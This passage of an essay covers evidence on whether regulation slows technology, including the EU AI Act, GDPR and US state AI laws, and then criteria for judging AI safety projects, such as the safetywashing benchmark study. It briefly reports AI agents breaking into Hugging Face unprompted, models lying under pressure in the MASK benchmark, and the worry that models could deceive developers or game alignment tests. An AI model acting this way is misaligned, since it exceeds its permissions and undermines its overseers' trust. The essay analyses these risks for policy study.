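Rules can also bring a safer technology sooner. In 1970, the US Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90 percent by 1975, and to do the same for nitrogen oxides by 1976. Carmakers objected that they could not do this in time. The Environmental Protection Agency gave them an extra year and set weaker interim limits, but most new American cars of the 1975 model year came with catalytic converters, which make exhaust less harmful. Honda met the original 1975 standard with a redesigned engine that needed no converter. Congress postponed and weakened the limit on nitrogen oxides, and converters that handled all three pollutants became common around 1981.

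Carmakers kept selling cars while their engineers worked on cleaner ones. They could do both partly because inspectors could measure exhaust, so the law could limit emissions and leave the design to the engineers. Inventors had also built catalytic converters in the 1950s, so carmakers had to develop a known idea rather than discover a new one.

A similar rule might work for the parts of AI safety that people can measure, such as how often a model gives harmful answers to a fixed set of attacks. But nobody can yet measure whether a very capable model has good goals, and there is no neglected invention that would give it good goals. A strict deadline might only lead developers to train models that pass the test.

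In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The group was most worried about giving bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses. Scientists largely complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California recommended resuming most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned this advice into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them within a few years as the dangers came to look smaller. One constructive precaution was the development of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

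The pause lasted about seven months and did not prevent the first important medical product. Genentech, a new Californian company, and its partners made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982. But the guidelines affected how and where people worked. Genentech's partners built the insulin gene chemically, which the guidelines restricted less than copying genes from human cells. A rival team from Harvard wanted to use natural human DNA, so it took its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England.

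Nobody can know how soon insulin would have arrived without the pause. The case may also make pauses look easier than they would be for AI. Most of the scientists who could do these experiments in 1974 worked at universities and could study something else for seven months. Frontier developers are racing to sell their products, and OpenAI's general pauses in 2026 each lasted two weeks or less.

### Apps after the EU's data protection law

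The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use personal data, took effect across the EU in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law made about a third of the apps disappear and halved the number of new ones. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law also cut the benefit people get from apps by about a third in the long run.

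NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the same work, reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40 percent, which suggests that the missing apps included some that people would have wanted. The researchers surveyed 650 German developers and concluded that the law had made apps slower and more expensive to develop. The law had also made apps less intrusive, which was its purpose.

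Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's App Store was subject to the same law but lost only about a tenth of its apps afterwards, continuing a decline that began in 2016.

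Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policy changes and thought the timing ruled them out, but they seem to have missed this one. The Oxford reply is convincing about the apps that disappeared but less so about the fall in new apps, because removing old apps does not stop anyone from launching new ones. Google's stricter checks may explain part of that fall, if they rejected copies of existing apps that would otherwise have counted as new.

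This evidence covers many small products, so it applies more to everyday AI applications than to frontier training. It also shows how easily people can blame a law for a company's decision.

### Late and missing AI models in Europe

The GDPR seems to be the main legal reason that some AI models reach Europe late. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and for the UK the figure was 7 percent. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mostly data protection law and especially its limits on training with personal data.

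People in the UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model, and people in the EU rarely did. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was in first place, but software developers there could build on it as soon as Americans could. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies. In the first five months of 2026, none of the companies delayed or withheld a public release in the EU or the UK, although some offered certain models only to selected organisations.

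The UK and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet the UK had fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to tougher enforcement in the EU and to regulators there taking longer to explain how the law applies to AI. If that is right, the EU could get models sooner without weakening data protection.

Unclear rules can delay work without ending it, as happened with Meta. In May 2024, the company told Europeans that it would train AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they filled in an objection form. CEPA, a policy research institute, reports that Meta paused the plan after Ireland's regulator said it violated the GDPR. Meta resumed about a year later, after regulators gave more guidance.

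GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, but it is too early for this to be very reassuring. The act's duties on general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026. According to Figueiredo (2026), the researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers. They also had to rely on public sources to learn why each model was delayed, and a company may find it convenient to blame a regulator.

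Apple's dispute with the European Commission shows how hard it can be to judge such explanations. In June 2026, Apple said it could not offer Siri AI, its new assistant, on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Chan (2026) reports in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which makes large technology companies open their platforms to rivals. Apple said the act would force it to give other assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections. A Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the act prevented the launch and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption.

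Lung says in *Regulators refusing to engage* that Europeans would still get Siri AI on their Macs, while Apple was holding it back in China because of local requirements. Even if Apple is right to blame the Digital Markets Act for the delay in Europe, that law exists to protect competition, so the delay is not a result of AI safety rules.

In a survey of small technology companies in the EU and UK, six in ten reported delayed access to frontier models, according to ACT, a trade group for app developers that has received much of its funding from Apple. This is compatible with GovAI's lower figure of 11 percent, because one late model can affect thousands of companies. Nearly 60 percent of developers said they had delayed a launch of their own, and more than a third said they had removed or weakened features to comply with rules. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds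 ahead, report finds* describes what appears to be the same survey and adds that 60 percent had made no such changes. The survey figures do not show how many of the lost features were useful and how many handled people's data carelessly.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, the part of the Act most likely to affect everyday AI. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment delaying them took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties were due to begin.

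| Part of the AI Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | August 2026 | August 2027 |

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test AI under a regulator's supervision and get advice on the rules. The EU postponed this constructive part of its AI law along with the restrictive ones.

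The rules were delayed partly because companies did not know how to comply. If companies follow an official technical standard, regulators presume that they meet the matching requirement. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, said the extra time would ensure that standards and guidelines were ready before the rules applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, also wanted to make Europe more competitive, according to its statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

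The changes did not satisfy people who think the act is too strict. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic.

Others think the delay encourages the wrong behaviour. Soares (2026) explains in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the duties generally do not apply to a system already on the market unless its developer changes it significantly. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 might therefore never have to comply. Companies whose systems would face the heaviest duties have the most to gain from launching early, so announcing a restriction long in advance can speed up the work it covers.

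Estimates of the cost vary widely, partly because people count different things. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, says the Commission estimated €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. A company that sells such a system to 200 customers could recover that by charging each about €120 to €200 more, but a company that builds one for its own use would bear the whole cost.

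The Center for Data Innovation, which is part of ITIF and partly funded by technology companies, estimated in 2021 that the EU's AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. It relied on figures from a study that the European Commission had paid for. The study's researchers objected that their highest figure applied only to high-risk systems at companies that had none of the required practices in place.

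The act may also affect research. *Position* (2025), a legal analysis of the act's exemptions, argues that its duties apply to research more often than researchers and lawmakers realised. For example, someone who publishes a model with a conference paper could be liable. The paper interprets the law and does not measure how many researchers have dropped or changed a project because of it.

### Predictions about California and New York

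SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required the developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI predicted that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Other opponents expected it to damage university research and open-source AI. Anthropic thought the amended bill would probably do more good than harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, so these predictions were never tested.

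A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require audits or a way to shut models down. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in San Francisco and continued to release frontier models. The main delays they announced this year followed security failures or worrying test results.

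This is good evidence that SB 53 has not caused an exodus. We can't infer much from it about smaller effects, because we don't know what the companies would have released without the law. They were publishing safety plans before the law required them to, so the new duties may have changed their work very little.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Some critics predicted that developers would keep their best models out of the state. Alex Bores, who sponsored the act in the state assembly, thought its duties were too light to make companies abandon such a large market. The act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it is too soon to tell which prediction is right.

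Lawmakers have tended to soften the strictest AI laws before anyone could observe their effects. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026 with one that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Most evidence about the effects of American AI laws therefore comes from mild ones. The small burden these laws impose is not evidence that a strict licence or a cap on computing power would also impose a small one.

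### Whether Congress should override state laws

The White House says that differing state laws hold back American AI, and in March 2026 it asked Congress to override those it considers too burdensome. It wants states to keep enforcing general laws on fraud and child protection, but not to regulate AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Development can be hard to separate from use. Texas, for example, prohibits developing AI that encourages suicide, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

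Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), put the industry's case in a debate on 1 December, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). His best example is a conflict over children's safety, where some laws require a company to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information it can collect or keep to do so. Schruers also argued that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses, and that some services might withdraw from a state.

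CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That revenue depends on CCIA's assumption that state laws slow adoption, which is the point in dispute. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131.

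Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, defended state laws in the same debate. He said states had acted because Congress had not, and that they could test different approaches for Congress to learn from. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he opposed a proposal to block some state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

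Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, accepted that a federal law could provide consistency but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, has taken a similar approach in rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The original bill would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Her new version would set a minimum standard and override only weaker state laws.

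A federal minimum standard would not give the industry a single set of rules, because any state could still require more. A company could follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, though this would be expensive. If two states' rules contradicted each other, however, no company could comply with both. Congress could remove the industry's strongest complaint by resolving such contradictions, without overriding every stricter law.

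The dispute remains unresolved in December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that existing federal law overrides some state AI laws. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override a state law.

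Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes a floor more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may proceed without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who has not accepted her changes. But Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. None of the three people in the December debate expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

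### Claims that safety rules slow AI and concentrate power

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, argues for regulating harmful uses of AI instead of trying to make the technology itself safe. In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, Ng (2025) wrote that the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park had slowed European AI development without making anyone safer, but he presented this as a belief and gave no data. The summit produced declarations and promises of testing but no binding rules, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act two years earlier. GovAI traced most of the delays it studied to data protection law, which is older still. Ng's general complaint about the burden of European regulation has better support than his claim about Bletchley.

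He compares AI to a laptop, which is safe or unsafe depending on how people use it. He contrasts this with an aeroplane, which can crash even with a skilled pilot if it is badly built. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 although nobody had told them to, so at least some AI agents are more like the aeroplane than the laptop.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, worries more about who would hold the technology. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer. Preventing misuse would therefore require keeping the full model from the public and offering only a restricted service. The few companies with full access could use it to build better models, while newcomers would need permission to compete. Others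 would have a strong reason to steal the models, which are easy to copy. Eventually, a few companies or thieves could become more powerful than any state.

This argument is strongest against a licence that also covers open-weight models, since it could remove some of the leaders' closest competitors. It is much weaker against a law like SB 53, which requires reports but not permission. Frontier AI is concentrated even without licensing, because few organisations can afford to train it.

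Howard would regulate high-risk uses, require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and leave development unregulated. He argues that because a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it, "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". The incidents of 2026 are a serious problem for this view because they happened during training and testing. Howard could reply that running a model in a test is a use, but then rules on use would have to cover what developers do in their own laboratories.

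His alternative can also favour large companies. A cost of €40,400 for each high-risk system is trivial to a company with billions in revenue, but it could pay much of a start-up employee's salary for a year. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, though the French evidence suggests that some would then avoid growing.

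## Judging a project by what it builds

A company's size is a poor guide to whether its work makes AI safer, though lawmakers may go easier on small companies. Donors, engineers and regulators can instead look at the work itself. They might check its design against a list, compare what it adds to safety with what it adds to general ability, or consider what people will use it for, but a project can pass any of these tests and still do harm.

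### The checklist for Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute wrote one of the earliest lists, its Guidelines on Friendly AI, and took the theory behind it from *Creating Friendly AI*. A companion document, "Features of Friendly AI", summarised the main design features. They included:

- **A single top-level goal.** The AI wants only to be friendly, and wants other things only because it predicts that they will serve this goal. It would try to improve itself, for example, only if it expected the improvement to benefit people.
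- **Uncertainty about that goal.** The AI treats its description of friendliness as a hypothesis, so a correction from its programmers counts as evidence. An AI that considered its goals correct by definition would resist any change to them.
- **Controlled ascent.** If the AI becomes able to improve itself very quickly, it waits when its programmers ask for time to catch up.

*Creating Friendly AI*, Alex_Altair's wiki summary of the book, explains that programmers need these features at different stages. Uncertainty about goals becomes necessary once an AI can resist changes to them, and controlled ascent matters only when rapid self-improvement is possible. A project could therefore lack some of the features for a good reason.

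Yudkowsky warned against relying on such a list, because "surface correspondence of features means nothing in AI". Some developers had boasted that their systems copied the parallel architecture of the human brain, when the systems were closer to an earthworm's brain. An inspector could check whether a project had used some of the recommended features, but Yudkowsky saw no way to verify that its programmers had been honest with themselves when they taught the AI its values. He thought lists of features, test problems and performance measures could help people judge a project if they also used other evidence.

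Hibbard found a different weakness in the guidelines. They depended on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, so a wealthy company could define them to suit itself and then claim to comply. Yudkowsky admitted in reply that the theory was incomplete. He wrote that a finished version would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. In 2005, Hibbard's *SIAI CV critique* acknowledged that the institute's newer theory no longer relied on the undefined words, though he thought it had other faults.

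The original list is hard to apply today because nobody writes a language model's goals as a separate part that an inspector could read. Yudkowsky's warning still applies to newer lists. A developer can truthfully report that it used refusal training and filtered its data, but this doesn't show that those methods worked.

### Comparing the gain in safety with the gain in ability

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed judging a project by its results. Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed out that greater intelligence can help a model avoid accidents but can also make it more dangerous if it has bad goals or a malicious user. If a model scores better on a safety test but has also become more capable, it may therefore not be safer overall.

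Suppose two methods raise a model's safety score by the same amount, but one leaves the model's general ability unchanged while the other also makes it better at reasoning. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the extra ability a "capabilities externality", another name for capability spillover. They prefer the method without it because that method's effect on risk is clearer.

"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" includes a question sheet, called an X-Risk Sheet, for researchers to fill in about their own safety papers. It covers how the work would reduce existential risk, whether it depends on people being reliable, and whether using it would put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Researchers also have to explain how the work improves safety more than general ability and describe a way it might bring danger closer. They should consider whether the work would make AI better at planning, following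 instructions, doing research or other general skills.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend that researchers measure how much their method improves a safety score, and then how much it improves scores that track general ability. Their example is anomaly detection, or recognising inputs unlike those a model saw in training. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, so a developer gets some improvement just by making a classifier more accurate. A method that improves anomaly detection without improving accuracy adds something the developer would not otherwise have had.

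The researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* and *Safety Pretraining* came close to this standard, because they measured general performance as well as safety.

The comparison is difficult when a method improves both scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika speak of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but the two scores have no common unit, so nobody can say whether ten points of anomaly detection are worth one point of accuracy. Their recommendation is therefore most useful when the effect on general ability is close to zero.

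This standard is also hard to apply to projects with indirect effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika say it would be simplistic to demand that all safety work reduce risk directly. A model's test scores would not show whether making a safety feature cheaper persuaded more developers to use it, or whether a better safety culture prevented accidents that nobody foresaw.

Hendrycks and Mazeika answer three objections to avoiding spillover. One comes from researchers who say they must advance general ability to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected safety problems do not require this, and that safety researchers can use the abilities everyone else is already developing. This is a good answer for a small laboratory, which can study a powerful model it did not build if it has enough access.

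Others say that a well-intentioned team should race to build powerful AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead, and think that even a team that could might reduce risk more by spending the money on safety research. The last objection is that safety work could create false confidence and lead companies to release models sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept this as a danger to watch for, but in 2022 they thought a more obvious problem was that many companies had no credible safety effort.

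### The safetywashing test

To compare safety with ability, researchers need a safety score that measures something other than ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks meet this requirement. The title is their term for presenting an improvement in general ability as an improvement in safety. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.

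Their method for language models has four steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Rescale each test so that its scores have the same average and spread.
2. Find the combination of tests along which the models differ most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis. Each model's position along it is its capability score.
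3. Give the same models a safety benchmark, scored so that a higher number means safer.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores, and between the safety scores and the computing power used to train the models.

They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. It is 100 percent if the models rank in the same order on safety and capability, and −100 percent if one order is the exact reverse of the other. If there are five models and the two rankings differ only in that the top two models are swapped, it is 90 percent.

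The main analysis covered 26 chat models. Among the examples Ren and colleagues list, capability scores ranged from −7.56 for a small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mixtral model. The table shows some of the correlations.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
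| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answers very hard science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that try to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
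| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% | −85.7% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measure general ability. They included QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge. A developer could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then describe this as progress on safety.

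Small differences in the measure can matter a lot. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time, while another is always 90 percent confident and is right 90 percent of the time. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, would still give them different errors, 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) and 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1), because the score also depends on accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that it had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy in chat models, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

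They prefer this kind of redesign to asking people to use a misleading benchmark carefully. The bias test BBQ includes unambiguous questions intended as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on the unambiguous questions have a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind has reported them as a measure of safety. Researchers also have reasons to call ordinary work safety work, since the label can improve a company's image or a grant application. A donor can therefore learn more from a benchmark's correlation with capability than from a project's title or its team's reputation.

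### Objections to the test

A property can matter even if it improves with ability. People need truthful models, for example, even though larger models tend to be more truthful. Ren and colleagues do not deny this, but they argue that if ordinary development will solve a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on problems that will remain. This is reasonable advice about priorities, but it depends on the improvement being large enough and coming soon enough. A model that gives dangerous medical advice once in a thousand conversations may be better than its predecessor and still do a lot of harm.

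A high correlation also leaves some variation unexplained. Capability has a correlation of 78.7 percent with the models' ranks on MT-Bench, so it accounts for about 62 percent of the variation in those ranks (the square of the correlation). For Chatbot Arena the figure is only 39 percent. Ren and colleagues call the correlations high even by the standards of ability tests, which have an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, but Chatbot Arena falls below that average. A fairer standard is how closely the ability tests follow the capability score itself. The score accounts for 70.8 percent of their variance, so a typical test should have a correlation of about 84 percent with it (the square root of 0.708). By this standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like ability tests, but Chatbot Arena does not.

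The sample is also small. If the 26 models were independent, a correlation of 62 percent would have a margin of error from roughly 30 to 82 percent. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40 percent as low, so the true correlation could be above or below that threshold. Many of the models belong to the same families, which makes the uncertainty larger.

A low correlation with ability does not show that a benchmark is good. Random numbers would have almost none, and Ren and colleagues say clearly that their test cannot establish quality. A strongly negative correlation can be misleading too. A model that knows nothing and guesses every answer will do very well on WMDP, which gives better scores for ignorance of dangerous subjects. WMDP is useful for checking whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a capable model, but choosing the model with the best score would be a mistake.

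The test also evaluates benchmarks, whereas donors usually have to evaluate projects. TruthfulQA is a poor way to compare the safety of small and large models. But if a new method raises a particular model's score without changing that model's general ability, the method has probably done something useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements would show this, but the correlation across models would not.

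Ren and colleagues also draw a broader conclusion, which their evidence supports less well. They call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research, because its arguments are poor at predicting which benchmark scores rise with general ability. But people who worry about alignment mostly worry about what a very capable model would do when it could deceive or overpower its developers. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that if such problems persist, today's alignment benchmarks fail to capture them, so the results could reflect bad benchmarks rather than a mistaken concern. The study also left out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks.

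Some of the same researchers later built a test that avoids one of these problems. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, separates honesty from accuracy. The researchers ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts that belief, so a model that sincerely believes something false is inaccurate but not dishonest. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a developer could not rely on size alone to improve honesty.

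The results of any such test can change. ANLI, a collection of questions chosen because they fooled earlier language models, may once have measured something other than capability, but its correlation with capability had reached 81.5 percent by 2024. Ren and colleagues therefore want researchers to recalculate the correlations as training methods change. They also think the best safety methods become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical knowledge out of training data does so. If all developers adopted such a method, safety scores would rise with capability, and the benchmark would start to fail the safetywashing test because the research had succeeded.

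### What the system is for

Benchmarks cannot show whether people will use a system to extend their abilities or to replace themselves. In 2025, Buterin contrasted AI that becomes an independent, self-copying form of life with AI that works like a powered suit for the human mind. He fears the independent kind could leave people permanently powerless. His distinction resembles the one between agents and tool AI, but it focuses more on whether people become more capable.

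Someone applying this criterion could ask how long a system acts before a person makes a decision, and whether that person could do the work without the system. A code editor that suggests changes to a scientist's program would do well, while an agent that chooses its own research projects and copies itself to other computers would do badly.

This criterion can favor dangerous projects and count against safe ones. A tool that extends people's minds also helps a person who wants to build a weapon, while an autonomous system that only searches for vaccines might be quite safe, although it extends nobody's mind. People can also come to let a tool make decisions for them without any change to its design, as happened when doctors grew to trust APACHE more.

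In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that companies are putting too much effort into AI that automates jobs and monitors employees, and too little into AI that makes workers' skills more valuable. They would tax employing people and owning equipment or algorithms more equally, so that companies have less reason to automate just to save tax. They would also fund research on AI that complements workers, and set up a government centre of expertise to advise whether tools sold as complementary are good enough for publicly funded schools and healthcare.

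It can be hard to tell from a tool's design whether it will complement workers. The same tool can help or harm them as a group, depending on how much demand rises when prices fall. For example, software that helps electricians diagnose faults might let each one do 25 percent more jobs. If lower prices increase demand by 40 percent, the industry needs 12 percent more electricians (1.4 ÷ 1.25 = 1.12). If demand rises by only 10 percent, it needs 12 percent fewer.

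This criterion also leaves out most catastrophic risks. Software that helped biologists make more dangerous viruses would still complement their work. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson offer a way to judge AI's effects on wages and skills, so a project that does well on it still needs a separate assessment of its dangers.

### Three hard cases

The criteria often disagree about real projects. The table gives a rough verdict on three of them.

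| Question | Learning from human feedback | Automated alignment researchers | Cyber model released first to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it improve safety more than ability? | Depends on which preferences it teaches | Depends on what research they speed up | No for the model, perhaps for the release plan |
| Do the usual benchmarks separate safety from ability? | Mostly not | Mostly not | Yes, and the model is likely to do badly |
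| Does it extend human minds? | Yes, for an assistant | Less as they become more independent | Yes, if engineers direct it |
| Does it complement workers? | Varies by job | Uncertain | Probably, for security staff |

**Learning from human feedback** made models both safer and more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Models trained this way were also more truthful and produced less toxic text, but they did slightly worse on some standard tests of ability.

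On those tests, the method seems to have very little spillover. But a model that follows instructions is much easier to sell, and OpenAI used similar training to make ChatGPT, whose success drew money and competitors into AI. A researcher who measured general ability before and after training would have missed this effect.

Hendrycks and Mazeika anticipated this kind of problem. They noted that people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model on preferences about summaries or computer code can make it more capable in general. They suggested modelling more lasting values instead, such as moral principles and things that are good in themselves. By their standard, training a model to refuse dangerous requests is easier to defend as safety work than training it to write better code, even if a developer uses the same method for both.

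Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers had to get this simple approach working before they could study harder alignment problems, and that it had done relatively little to speed up AI. Anyone judging RLHF therefore has to estimate what developers would have done without it. If they would soon have found another way to make models follow instructions, RLHF did little to speed up AI. If not, the researchers helped start the commercial race that many of them now want to slow down.

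**Automated alignment researchers**, which Anthropic reported on in August 2026, are AI systems that do alignment research. Their purpose is constructive, but the skills they need are also useful for making AI more powerful. For this reason, Hendrycks and Mazeika treat progress in automated research as a warning sign in their question sheet.

Whether the systems help depends on which they speed up more, alignment research or capability research. Suppose that, without them, a company would have three years to work on alignment before it could build a dangerous model. If the systems make capability research twice as fast and alignment research four times as fast, the company has only a year and a half, but it does six years' worth of alignment research in that time. If they instead make capability research four times as fast and alignment research twice as fast, it has nine months and does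 only a year and a half's worth.

Even equal acceleration could be harmful. If both kinds of research become three times as fast, the company can still do three years' worth of alignment research before the dangerous model arrives, but it does so in one calendar year. That leaves less time for laws and other slow defences.

Capability research will probably benefit more by default, because an AI system can easily learn whether a change to a training method improved a test score. It is much harder to learn whether an alignment method would work on a model that was trying to deceive people. Automated researchers might produce methods that do well on the available tests without solving the problem, and benchmarks for scalable oversight would not help much to detect this, since they mostly measure general ability. To show that such a project favours safety, its developer would have to measure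 the speed-up in both kinds of research and say how it divides the systems' time between them.

A model strong in cybersecurity looks bad if we judge only the model, because its knowledge helps attackers. Ren and colleagues found that such knowledge correlates closely with general ability. But if defenders get the model first, they can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar, so the release plan might reduce risk even though the model alone increases it.

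A head start helps only if people install the repairs. Suppose defenders find 80 percent of the flaws the model can discover, and 70 percent of computers receive each repair before attackers get a similar model. The repairs would close 56 percent of the openings (0.8 × 0.7), leaving 44 percent for attackers to use. If the repairs reached 95 percent of computers, 24 percent would remain. Hospitals and factories that cannot easily update their equipment could be worse off, because a published repair often shows attackers where the flaw is.

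The developer does not fully control how long the head start lasts either. If open-weight models are only about four months behind the leaders, as Mozilla estimated, attackers may soon have a comparable model whatever the original developer does. This is a reason to give defenders access quickly, but a company that builds such a model early may also hasten the danger if others learn from its work. Releasing the model to defenders first also does not reduce the risk of accidents during training and testing.

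The developer also has to decide who counts as a defender. A security company may test only its customers' networks, while an intelligence agency could use the same model to protect its own country's computers and break into another country's.

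## Judging a project by who runs it and how

The developer of a cyber model decides who counts as a defender, and testing the model cannot show whether the developer will decide well. Some criteria therefore cover who controls the developer and whether outsiders can check that it keeps its promises.

### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

Yudkowsky often complained that there was no good AGI project to join, so in 2017 an AI researcher asked him to describe one. His answer, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), lists six requirements and describes several levels of performance for each. The table summarizes the three levels that apply to all six requirements.

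| Dimension | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
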